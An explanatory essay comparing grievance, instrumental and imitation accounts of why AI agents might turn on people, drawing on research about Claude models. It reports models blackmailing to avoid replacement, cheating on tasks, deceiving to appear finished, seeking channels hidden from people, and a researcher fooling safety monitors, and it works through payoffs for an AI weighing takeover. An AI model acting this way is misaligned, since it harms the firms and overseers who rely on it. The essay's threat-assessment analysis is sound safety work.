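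In an ordinary chat, a model playing a bitter character only produces text. But an agent's software runs some of what the model writes as commands. If the character's next line is a command to copy the model to an outside server, the software makes the copy.

Models seem to borrow from fiction about AI. Marks and his co-authors started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a line of private reasoning about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. Because they had introduced the idea of a secret goal, the result is evidence that Claude draws on such writing, but not that it has a hidden plan.

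These steps can all happen whether or not the model feels anything, just as a novelist can write a furious letter while calm or become angry while writing it.

### Desperation, calm and anger inside Claude

Researchers can now look inside a model for something that works like an emotion. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded which pattern of internal activity went with each emotion. To check the patterns, they gave Claude messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" pattern strengthened and the "calm" pattern weakened.

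The researchers also ran a version of the blackmail experiment, in which Claude plays an email assistant called Alex and an executive who is having an affair will soon replace it. An unreleased early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. The "desperate" pattern spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained. The researchers strengthened or weakened the patterns to test whether they caused the behaviour.

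| Change to the pattern | What the model did |
|---|---|
| "Desperate" strengthened | Blackmailed more often |
| "Calm" strengthened | Blackmailed less often |
| "Calm" pushed in the opposite direction | Gave extreme responses, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" |
| "Nervous" weakened | Blackmailed more often |
| "Anger" moderately strengthened | Blackmailed more often |
| "Anger" greatly strengthened | Revealed the affair to the whole company |

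The last result looks most like a grievance. Revealing the affair gives up Alex's only leverage, so it is a poor way to avoid replacement, but one might expect it from somebody who wants to hurt the executive more than to keep the job. However, the researchers had induced the anger themselves, and they didn't show that mistreating a model would produce anger that strong. In the unaltered run they describe, the pattern that stood out was desperation, which suggests a response to a threat more than to an injustice.

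In another test, anger arose without such interference when a user wanted help keeping young, lower-income people with high-spending habits engaged with a product. If that was indignation, it was on behalf of other people.

The researchers found similar effects on programming tasks that Claude could pass only by cheating. Strengthening "desperate" made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The lack of angry language in transcripts, including those from the Hugging Face incident, is therefore weaker evidence about motive than it seems.

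The emotion patterns are mostly short-lived. They follow whatever emotion matters to the text at that moment, so they can represent the executive's desperation in one passage and Alex's in the next. This doesn't look much like a grudge, which would have to last. The notes that overworked agents left for their successors are one way a grudge might do so. Anthropic draws no conclusion about whether Claude feels anything.

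### Training on good and bad examples

A description of an AI can alone change a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it responded in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Stories about hostile AI might affect models in the same way.

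*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most of the material about AI removed (about 9% of the documents), including passages about fictional machines such as HAL. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI acted harmfully in the third version's documents and did the right thing in the fourth's. The invented documents imitated research papers, news reports, science fiction and other kinds of writing.

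Each model then answered 4,174 questions that offered two possible actions. The harmful action would help an AI with goals of its own, for instance by letting it avoid shutdown.

| Training text | Harmful choices on questions the invented documents covered | Harmful choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
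| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose the harmful action less often, so ordinary writing about AI probably does some harm. But adding more bad examples had only a small effect, and none on questions the documents didn't cover. Adding good examples had a much larger effect. Random choice would produce the harmful action half the time, so the first and third versions may not have strongly favored either option.

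The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the second version also lacked news and research about AI. It also doesn't test resentment, because the harmful actions were ones an AI might take on the instrumental model, such as protecting its own values from change. So an AI may learn from human writing to act as if it had instrumental reasons to resist.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. The version with extra bad examples now did better than the one with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. However, some ways of adding the bad examples later in pre-training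 increased harmful choices, and the increase remained after post-training. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and it is unclear how far the results apply to a large model that acts as an agent.

### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic wrote on X that the original source of its models' blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

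*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that statement, attributes the blackmail mostly to a tendency from pre-training that later training failed to remove, rather than to Anthropic's own training accidentally encouraging it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which it had no tools. When it had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs in such stories behave. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage cancer research in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have been tied partly to a character called Claude and to have applied less to other characters it could play.

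The researchers then tried to change those expectations by training a model on fiction about AIs that behaved well. None of the stories were written to resemble the tests, but the model misbehaved less when tested. A larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through further training with rewards.

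Showing Claude the right action was less effective than explaining it. Training on examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by training Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This fits the imitation model, because a single refusal is compatible with many characters, including one who only fears getting caught, while a thoughtful explanation suggests a character who would also behave well elsewhere.

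Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time, while every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. But a perfect score on one test doesn't mean a model is safe. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud when acting as agents.

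The success of the stories is good evidence that writing about AI affects what models do. It is weaker evidence that hostile stories caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause of the problem. A more direct test would remove only fiction about hostile AI from a large model's pre-training data.

The reasoning of the models that chose blackmail doesn't settle the question either. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasons that it must act because decommissioning would end its ability to do so. This is instrumental reasoning, but the model could have produced it by pursuing the goal, by imitating a character who was pursuing it, or both.

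### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion, sought channels where people couldn't read their messages, and written manifestos against humanity. Fortune (2026) quotes a science website's headline about a threatened "total purge" of humanity.

Much of this was misleading. 9to5Mac reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, found that the three most viral screenshots were fake. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

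Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents that acted on their own from agents that people were prompting. The software behind the agents normally woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person might prompt an agent at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

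If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, its score is about 0.16. If they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the score is 1.5. Li classed agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between.

Li also traced the origins of six viral phenomena, including the talk of consciousness and the anti-human manifestos. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

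These figures don't measure how much of the talk of revolt people wrote themselves, because timing is evidence only of when someone intervened. An agent that posts every four hours may be following its owner's standing instruction to play a revolutionary, and one that its owner wakes at midnight may choose its own words. Irregular posting could also have a technical cause. Li checked posts for signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, and found no significant relationship between those signs and the timing.

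Moltbook is therefore very poor evidence that AI agents spontaneously resent people. It fits the imitation model better, because the forum worked like Reddit, and another Fortune article (2026) describes the agents as mimicking communication from Reddit and other forums in their training data. Human prompts are also part of the context that can lead an agent to imitate a rebellious character.

Agents' hostility on Moltbook also seems to have depended on the conversation they were in. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over about a month, found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. But agents rarely escalated a quarrel, and usually stopped responding. They also drifted away from the personas in their profiles as they interacted more. A person with a serious grievance would be more likely to carry it from one conversation to the next.

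### Is role-play harmless?

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen argue that an agent's persona can matter even if its attitudes aren't real. They are responding to the objection that the agents in their experiment may only be playing characters. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't kill anyone, but an agent playing a character might process insurance claims or shortlist job applicants, and its decisions would affect people whether or not it was sincere.

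The actor is harmless mainly because the knife is a prop. The agent that pays suppliers has real passwords, so if it plays an embittered clerk who stops all payments, the suppliers don't get paid.

The objection has some force, however. A takeover would probably require an AI to pursue the same aim through many different tasks, and an AI playing a rebel may drop the role when its task changes. Such an AI is unlikely to overthrow a government, but it could still do serious damage within hours. Human writing also contains patient conspirators, and a model that played one well would keep working towards its aim through unrelated tasks.

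The objection also assumes that nothing outside the character affects what the model does. Marks and colleagues aren't sure of this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin. Claude would solve an easy probability problem if the coin landed heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. Claude only had to continue the user's message, but it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many versions of this test, the same model before post-training usually gave each about 50%. Claude's preferences had influenced text that its usual character wasn't supposed to be writing.

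In this case the preference was a good one. A resentful preference might spread in the same way, though nobody has shown that it would. Marks and his co-authors also raise the possibility that a model follows the plot of a story without any character planning the outcome. For example, a model might act out the familiar plot in which a helpful machine eventually turns on its makers, even if the machine character has no such plan at the start.

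### Telling imitated and lasting grievances apart

To find out whether an agent is briefly playing a wronged character or has a lasting grievance, researchers could test whether the grievance persists across contexts, whether the agent will give something up for it, and whether the grievance responds to redress.

For the first test, they could have a manager mistreat the agent that pays suppliers, then give the agent an unrelated job, such as tutoring a child in maths. The agent would keep an unemotional record of the mistreatment and have a chance to obstruct the manager. If the angry exchange had prompted it to play a part, it should now mostly pass up that chance. If it still obstructed the manager after the setting, tone and task had all changed, the grievance would look more lasting.

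An agent can complain without giving anything up, so they could then make obstructing the manager require a sacrifice, such as failing the new task or losing tools the agent has repeatedly chosen to keep. The more it gave up without gaining anything else, the harder it would be to dismiss the grievance as a matter of style. Sacrifice wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, though, because some fictional avengers give up everything and the agent could be imitating them.

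The test of redress can show whether agents are responding to the wrong done to them or to the mood of the scene. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mistreated agents obstruct the manager in 30% of runs. Some then receive a dull notice that the manager has corrected their record and restored their access. Others receive a cheerful message that corrects nothing. If obstruction falls to 5% after the notice but only to 28% after the cheerful message, the agents are responding to the wrong. If the cheerful message produces the large drop instead, they are responding to the tone.

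A thorough enough imitation would pass all three tests. An agent that has learned to play someone with a grudge, and does so in every context and whatever the consequences, has a lasting grievance for most practical purposes, whether or not it feels one. This could happen if saved memories restored the role at the start of each session, or if the agent were trained further on its own bitter transcripts.

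### How a poor analogy could become partly true

Human revolt is a poor guide to what an AI needs, since an AI has no obvious need for wages or rest, but it could become a better guide to how AI behaves. People write about machines that resent their servitude, developers train models on that writing, and firms give the models work that resembles servitude. If some models act out resentment, people write about that too, and later models learn from those reports. Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots already appears to influence the characters that newer ones play. Tice and colleagues call this kind of effect "self-fulfilling misalignment".

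Removing every robot story from the training data wouldn't completely break this cycle. Models would still learn from slave narratives, strike pamphlets and resignation letters, and could apply what they learned to an assistant that works without pay. Teaching models to deny that they deserve any moral consideration might not help either. Marks and his co-authors warn that a model might infer that its character is lying, perhaps because somebody forced it to, and might then portray the character as resenting the developer.

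So far, the effect seems fairly easy to counteract. In Tice's experiment, a small share of good examples had a much larger effect than the same share of bad ones, and Anthropic reduced blackmail with stories unrelated to blackmail. Human writing could also become less influential as developers train models more heavily with rewards, because this training may teach models ways of pursuing goals that don't come from any character. Marks and colleagues saw no clear sign of this during 2025 but think it plausible. If it happens, the goals that developers' rewards encourage would matter more.

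## Which model better informs threat assessment?

The instrumental model is the best starting point for judging which AI systems are dangerous, because it focuses on an AI's goals, abilities and access, and doesn't imply that a contented AI is safe. The other two models still matter, because imitation explains some current behaviour better, and an AI's complaints can be worth investigating even if nobody knows whether it feels anything.

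### Means, motive and opportunity

Threat assessment means judging who or what could do harm, how likely that is, what would give warning of it and what would reduce it. Threat assessors consider means, motive and opportunity before any harm is done, much as detectives do after a crime. They ask whether a person could do the harm, would want to, and would have the chance. A serious threat needs all three, so removing one is often enough to prevent the harm. For example, a clerk who wants to empty the firm's account but can't get into it poses little danger to it.

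METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and unpublished information about how they used them. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, discusses the findings in terms of motive, opportunity and means.

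The agents had considerable capabilities. When progress was easy to check, they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess motive, METR looked at what the companies' training rewarded and collected incidents from real use and from its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

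The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring software caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models have to write out their reasoning to do difficult tasks, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for a current model to do what the researcher did.

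METR judged that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The summary contains nothing about whether the agents felt badly treated. METR inferred motive from what training rewarded and what agents did when a task was hard, which is the evidence someone using the instrumental model would examine. The exercise at Anthropic shows what a hostile AI might get away with, but it isn't evidence about Claude's motives, because the researcher was told to be hostile.

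In Carlsmith's framework, an AI's motive to attempt a takeover depends partly on its chance of success, so better monitoring can weaken its motive as well as limit its opportunity. Monitoring may not weaken the motive of an AI that acts out of anger instead of weighing its chances.

### What human saboteurs have in common

Grievance is much more prominent in research on people who sabotage their employers. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which current or former staff or contractors used computers to harm an American organization or someone in it. The US Secret Service carried out the study with CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University.

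| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A particular event or series of events set off the sabotage | 92% |
| The insider already had a grievance | 85% |
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% |
| Someone had noticed worrying or inappropriate behaviour | 80% |
| The insider planned the sabotage in advance | 62% |
| The insider had told others of negative feelings, a grievance or a wish to do harm | 58% |
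| The insider still had authorized access | 43% |

A system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the factory onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his co-workers, a program he had hidden on the server deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. In another case, which is close to a textbook example of relative deprivation, a city employee who had missed a promotion to finance director deleted files the day before the new director took office.

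These figures can't show how often insiders in general act from grievance. Keeney and her colleagues excluded incidents motivated mainly by money or the theft of information or property, so vengeful employees are a larger share of their sample than of all insiders who do harm. They also drew their cases from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and acknowledge that the cases may not be typical.

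The study also did not compare saboteurs with employees who had a grievance but did nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 of 100,000 employees have a grievance and 20 of the 100,000 commit sabotage. If 17 of those 20 have a grievance, matching the study's 85%, then an employee with a grievance is about 23 times as likely to commit sabotage as one without. But fewer than one in a thousand employees with a grievance does so. An employer should take grievances seriously without treating everyone who complains as a saboteur.

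An AI's complaints are a less reliable guide to the threat it poses than an employee's are, because a developer can train an AI to sound cheerful and may leave its goals unchanged. Employees can hide their anger too, but their employer can't quickly change how they express themselves.

The study's findings about access apply to AI more directly. In about a quarter of the cases, employers had failed to disable former employees' access. One organization closed a fired administrator's account but forgot about his remote access and the main system password, and he disabled the system for three days. Dismissal was also the most common trigger. A firm that plans to shut down an AI agent that pays its suppliers should therefore revoke the agent's passwords before the agent can read any email about the shutdown. This precaution makes sense whatever the agent's motive might be.

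### The three models compared

| | Grievance model | Instrumental model | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which systems are dangerous?** | Those that think they deserve better and resent not getting it | Capable ones with goals that people might obstruct | Those that easily slip into the role of a wronged or threatened machine |
| **When?** | After an insult, an unfair decision or a broken promise | When people are about to stop or change them, or when they expect to get away with it | When events or wording resemble a story about revolt |
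| **What are the warning signs?** | Complaints, demands and hostility towards particular people | Cheating on hard tasks, hiding actions, gathering unneeded access, or nothing at all | Melodramatic language, and behaviour that changes with names or phrasing |
| **What reduces the risk?** | Fair treatment and putting wrongs right | Better goals, less access, closer monitoring, or a bargain that serves the AI's goal | Training on better characters, and plainer prompts |
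| **What would count against the model?** | Mistreated agents resist no more than well-treated ones, even when they remember the mistreatment | Agents with lasting goals let people stop them when they could easily prevent it and have no competing reason to allow it | Resistance stays the same when the wording, plot and training stories change |

The entry "nothing at all" makes the instrumental model hard to test, because a capable AI may behave well only while people are watching. An assessor who treats bad behaviour as evidence of a dangerous goal, and good behaviour as evidence of a hidden one, can never learn that a system is safe. To avoid this, the assessor should decide in advance which results would be reassuring. One such result might be an agent repeatedly reporting its own profitable mistakes when it had good reason to think nobody would find them.

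### A contented AI with the wrong goal

Suppose an electricity company puts an extremely capable AI in charge of its network and trains it to keep the number of recorded power cuts low. The AI writes cheerful reports, thanks the engineers and says it loves its job.

This AI is about as safe as an AI can be on the grievance model, but it could be very dangerous on the instrumental model. The company wanted fewer power cuts, but training may have given the AI the goal of fewer recorded cuts, which it could achieve by disabling the sensors that detect them. Engineers who tried to repair the sensors would then be in its way, and it controls the network they work on.

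An assessor should compare the AI's records with an independent source, such as calls from customers who have lost power. It would also help to see what the AI does when the company changes how it counts power cuts. If the imitation model is right, the AI's cheerful character is somewhat reassuring, though that character might not last if the AI read that the company was about to replace it.

### A complaining chatbot with no tools

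A chatbot tells a customer that it is a slave, hates the company and will one day be free. The chatbot can only write replies in that conversation.

This case is most alarming under the grievance model, but the chatbot has almost no means of acting on what it writes. It could still upset the customer or talk them into doing something harmful, so the company should investigate and find out where else it uses the same AI model. If another copy runs the payroll, whatever made the chatbot play a rebel might have the same effect there, with worse results. Under the imitation model, the best place to look for the cause is the text just before the outburst.

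### An agent with an impossible task

A firm tells an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts by midnight. One of the files is corrupt, and nobody has noticed. The agent can report the problem, miss the deadline or invent the missing figures.

The Hugging Face incident and METR's findings about hard tasks both suggest a real risk that the agent will invent figures. On the instrumental model, the firm should check the agent's figures and reward it for saying when a task can't be done. Someone relying on the grievance model might search the agent's messages for anger and overlook false figures sent with a polite note. They might also advise the firm to avoid giving agents impossible tasks on the grounds that it is unfair, which would be good advice even if the agent had no sense of fairness.

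The agent with the accounts is less capable than the AI that runs the electricity network, but its case is more urgent for most firms because many already give agents long tasks, some of which will turn out to be impossible.

### Could good treatment prevent revenge?

The philosopher Agar (2019) warns in *Careful how you treat today's AI* that if people make AI so human-like that it can suffer, it might feel entitled to take revenge for how they treat it. He points out that there is no straightforward test for sentience, the capacity to suffer and feel pleasure, so people could create such a machine without realizing it and might keep treating it like earlier machines that felt nothing.

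Agar's examples of revenge come from television. In *Humans*, a robot sex worker called Niska kills a client who wanted to be rough with her, and explains that she was afraid. In *Westworld*, visitors to a theme park kill android hosts for fun until some of the hosts, who have secretly become sentient, retaliate. These stories illustrate Agar's fear but aren't evidence that it would come true. Suffering alone isn't enough to produce revenge, since Agar himself says that animals suffer but can't take revenge. An AI would also have to blame someone for its suffering, want to hurt them and have some way to do so.

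Still, courtesy takes little effort and is a reasonable precaution against an AI with human-like resentment. It might also help if the imitation model is right, because a respectful conversation is less likely to resemble the opening of a story about a slave revolt.

### A bargain with an AI that bears no grudge

Suppose an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, because success would let it use all the world's computers. It thinks it has a 10% chance of success, so an attempt is worth 10 to it on average. Continuing to obey people is worth 5.

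| What people do | Value of complying | Value of attempting a takeover | The AI's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 5 | 10 | Attempt it |
| Praise and thank the AI | 5 | 10 | Attempt it |
| Offer computing time worth 15 | 15 | 10 | Comply |
| Make the same offer when the chance of success is 30% | 15 | 30 | Attempt it |
| Offer nothing, but cut the chance of success to 4% | 5 | 4 | Comply |

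The computing time makes peace worth more to the AI than conflict because it helps the AI find prime numbers. Praise doesn't help with that, so it changes nothing. The AI never resented its treatment, and the computing time doesn't make it happier with how it is treated. Once the AI's chance of success reaches 30%, people would have to offer more than 30.

Kindness could deter an AI with a grievance. Suppose 60 of the 100 came from a wish to punish people who had mistreated it. If better treatment removed that wish, a takeover would be worth only 40, and an attempt with a 10% chance of success would be worth 4. The AI would then do better to comply. So people need to know what an AI wants before they can tell whether kindness would make them safer.

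The AI must also believe the offer. If a broken promise would leave it with the 5 it gets now, it should accept only if it thinks people are more likely than not to keep their word. It may be hard to convince the AI of this, because researchers often test AI systems with invented emails and false threats of shutdown. A well-informed AI therefore has reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test.

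Another drawback of bargaining is that if people offer more as the AI's chance of success rises, the AI has a reason to raise or exaggerate that chance. People can reduce this problem by also improving security, so that the AI gains more from trading than from becoming a greater threat.

### Why a right to exist may not be enough

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a detailed case for bargains of this kind. It proposes giving highly capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. The argument requires only that AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, can think strategically and have a realistic but uncertain chance of winning a conflict. They don't have to be conscious or hate anyone.

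At present an AI is its owner's property. The owner can delete or retrain it whenever something more useful comes along, and the law will take the owner's side. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
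| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein first consider a law that protects AI from the worst treatment, for instance by banning its deletion, but still lets people make it work for them. Suppose that under this law an obedient AI got a payoff of 1,500 and humans got 3,500. The AI would prefer this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

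This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, so they would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will keep honouring a right that costs them money, especially once it is no longer useful to them.

Contracts are more promising because both sides gain. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce thousands of small trades. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking.

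That calculation assumes that the trading will last. Suppose each trade carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending all future trade. The two sides could then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each, and a successful surprise attack would be worth more. Salib and Goldstein write that if later gains are valued less, more trades would generally be enough to make up for it. With their own numbers, however, an AI that values each trade even 0.1% less than the one before would never reach a total of 5,000 from trade. Larger or more frequent trades would help, as would anything that made a surprise attack less likely to succeed.

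People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI were better at everything. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would lose her $500 in legal fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could work on prime numbers. But the argument fails if keeping people alive uses energy that the AI values more than their work.

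An AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or political influence, or to make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would forbid these uses and base the penalties on how much power the AI stood to gain, since a violation might do no immediate harm. Rights make such penalties possible by giving the AI something to lose. Salib and Goldstein accept that none of this would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity easily and had no use for human labour. In their view, humanity dies with or without AI rights if the first systems considered for them are that powerful.

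### Moral reasons for treating AI well

Whether people owe an AI good treatment doesn't depend on whether it could hurt them. Agar quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equal suffering counts equally, whatever kind of being feels it. A hen in a factory farm will never take revenge on the farmer, but its suffering matters no less. The same is true of a chatbot without tools, if it can suffer.

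The safety argument would give little reason to grant rights to that chatbot, which is too weak to threaten anyone and may have nothing to trade. But it might support a generous bargain with a dangerous AI that feels nothing and to which people owe nothing. A policy based only on safety could therefore favour powerful AIs over vulnerable ones.

Salib and Goldstein still advise people who care about AI welfare to emphasize consciousness less when arguing for rights. Philosophers disagree about whether a conscious being matters morally if it cannot feel pain or pleasure, and scientists have no agreed theory of how consciousness arises. Salib and Goldstein also take factory farming as evidence that people seldom grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice. They think an AI with the right to make contracts could look after its own welfare, because it may know better than people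 do what is good for it. This is plausible for an AI that can bargain well and leave a bad deal, but much less plausible for one that its developers trained to accept any terms.

The two kinds of reason can also conflict. In the version of their model with only basic protections, people who became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI would be in more danger, because it could then gain 5,000 by attacking. This result depends on the payoffs chosen for the model, but a similar conflict could easily arise in practice if an AI that could suffer had to be confined because it was dangerous.

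### The cost of using the wrong model

Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents, of which 20 would sabotage it, and has time to inspect 50. It picks the 50 that complain most. If sabotage comes from grievance, those 50 might include 15 of the dangerous agents. If complaints are unrelated to sabotage, the 50 will include one dangerous agent on average. If the dangerous agents are careful to seem content, the 50 may include none of them.

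If the firm instead inspected the 50 agents with the most access to its money and systems, a mistake about motive would do less harm, because resentful and calculating agents both need passwords. This is the main practical advantage of starting with the instrumental model. Restricting access has a drawback too, because an agent that can't get into the accounts can't make payments.

False reassurance can also make an AI more dangerous. People tend to give more responsibility to a colleague who is pleasant and never complains, and a firm might do the same with an agent. If the agent has a bad goal, the firm has given it the means and opportunity to act on that goal. Training agents not to complain would make this misplaced trust more likely. Such training would also be a mistake on the grievance model, because the agent would still be resentful but would no longer give any warning.

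Relying too heavily on the instrumental model also has risks. A firm might dismiss an agent's complaints as meaningless and respond to each one with tighter restrictions, which could make matters worse if the agent did have something like resentment. The firm might also expect the prospect of being caught to deter the agent, as it would a calculating one. Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of the saboteurs they studied had not considered how severe the consequences might be for them. An agent acting from anger, or imitating someone who was, might be just as hard to deter.

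Someone who relies on the imitation model may decide that an agent's sabotage was only role-play, retrain the agent on stories about loyal machines, and give it back its passwords when it passes the old test. If a goal caused the sabotage, the agent may do it again in a situation the stories didn't cover. Ignoring imitation is also risky, because a security team that fills an agent's instructions with warnings about treacherous machines may lead the agent to imitate them.
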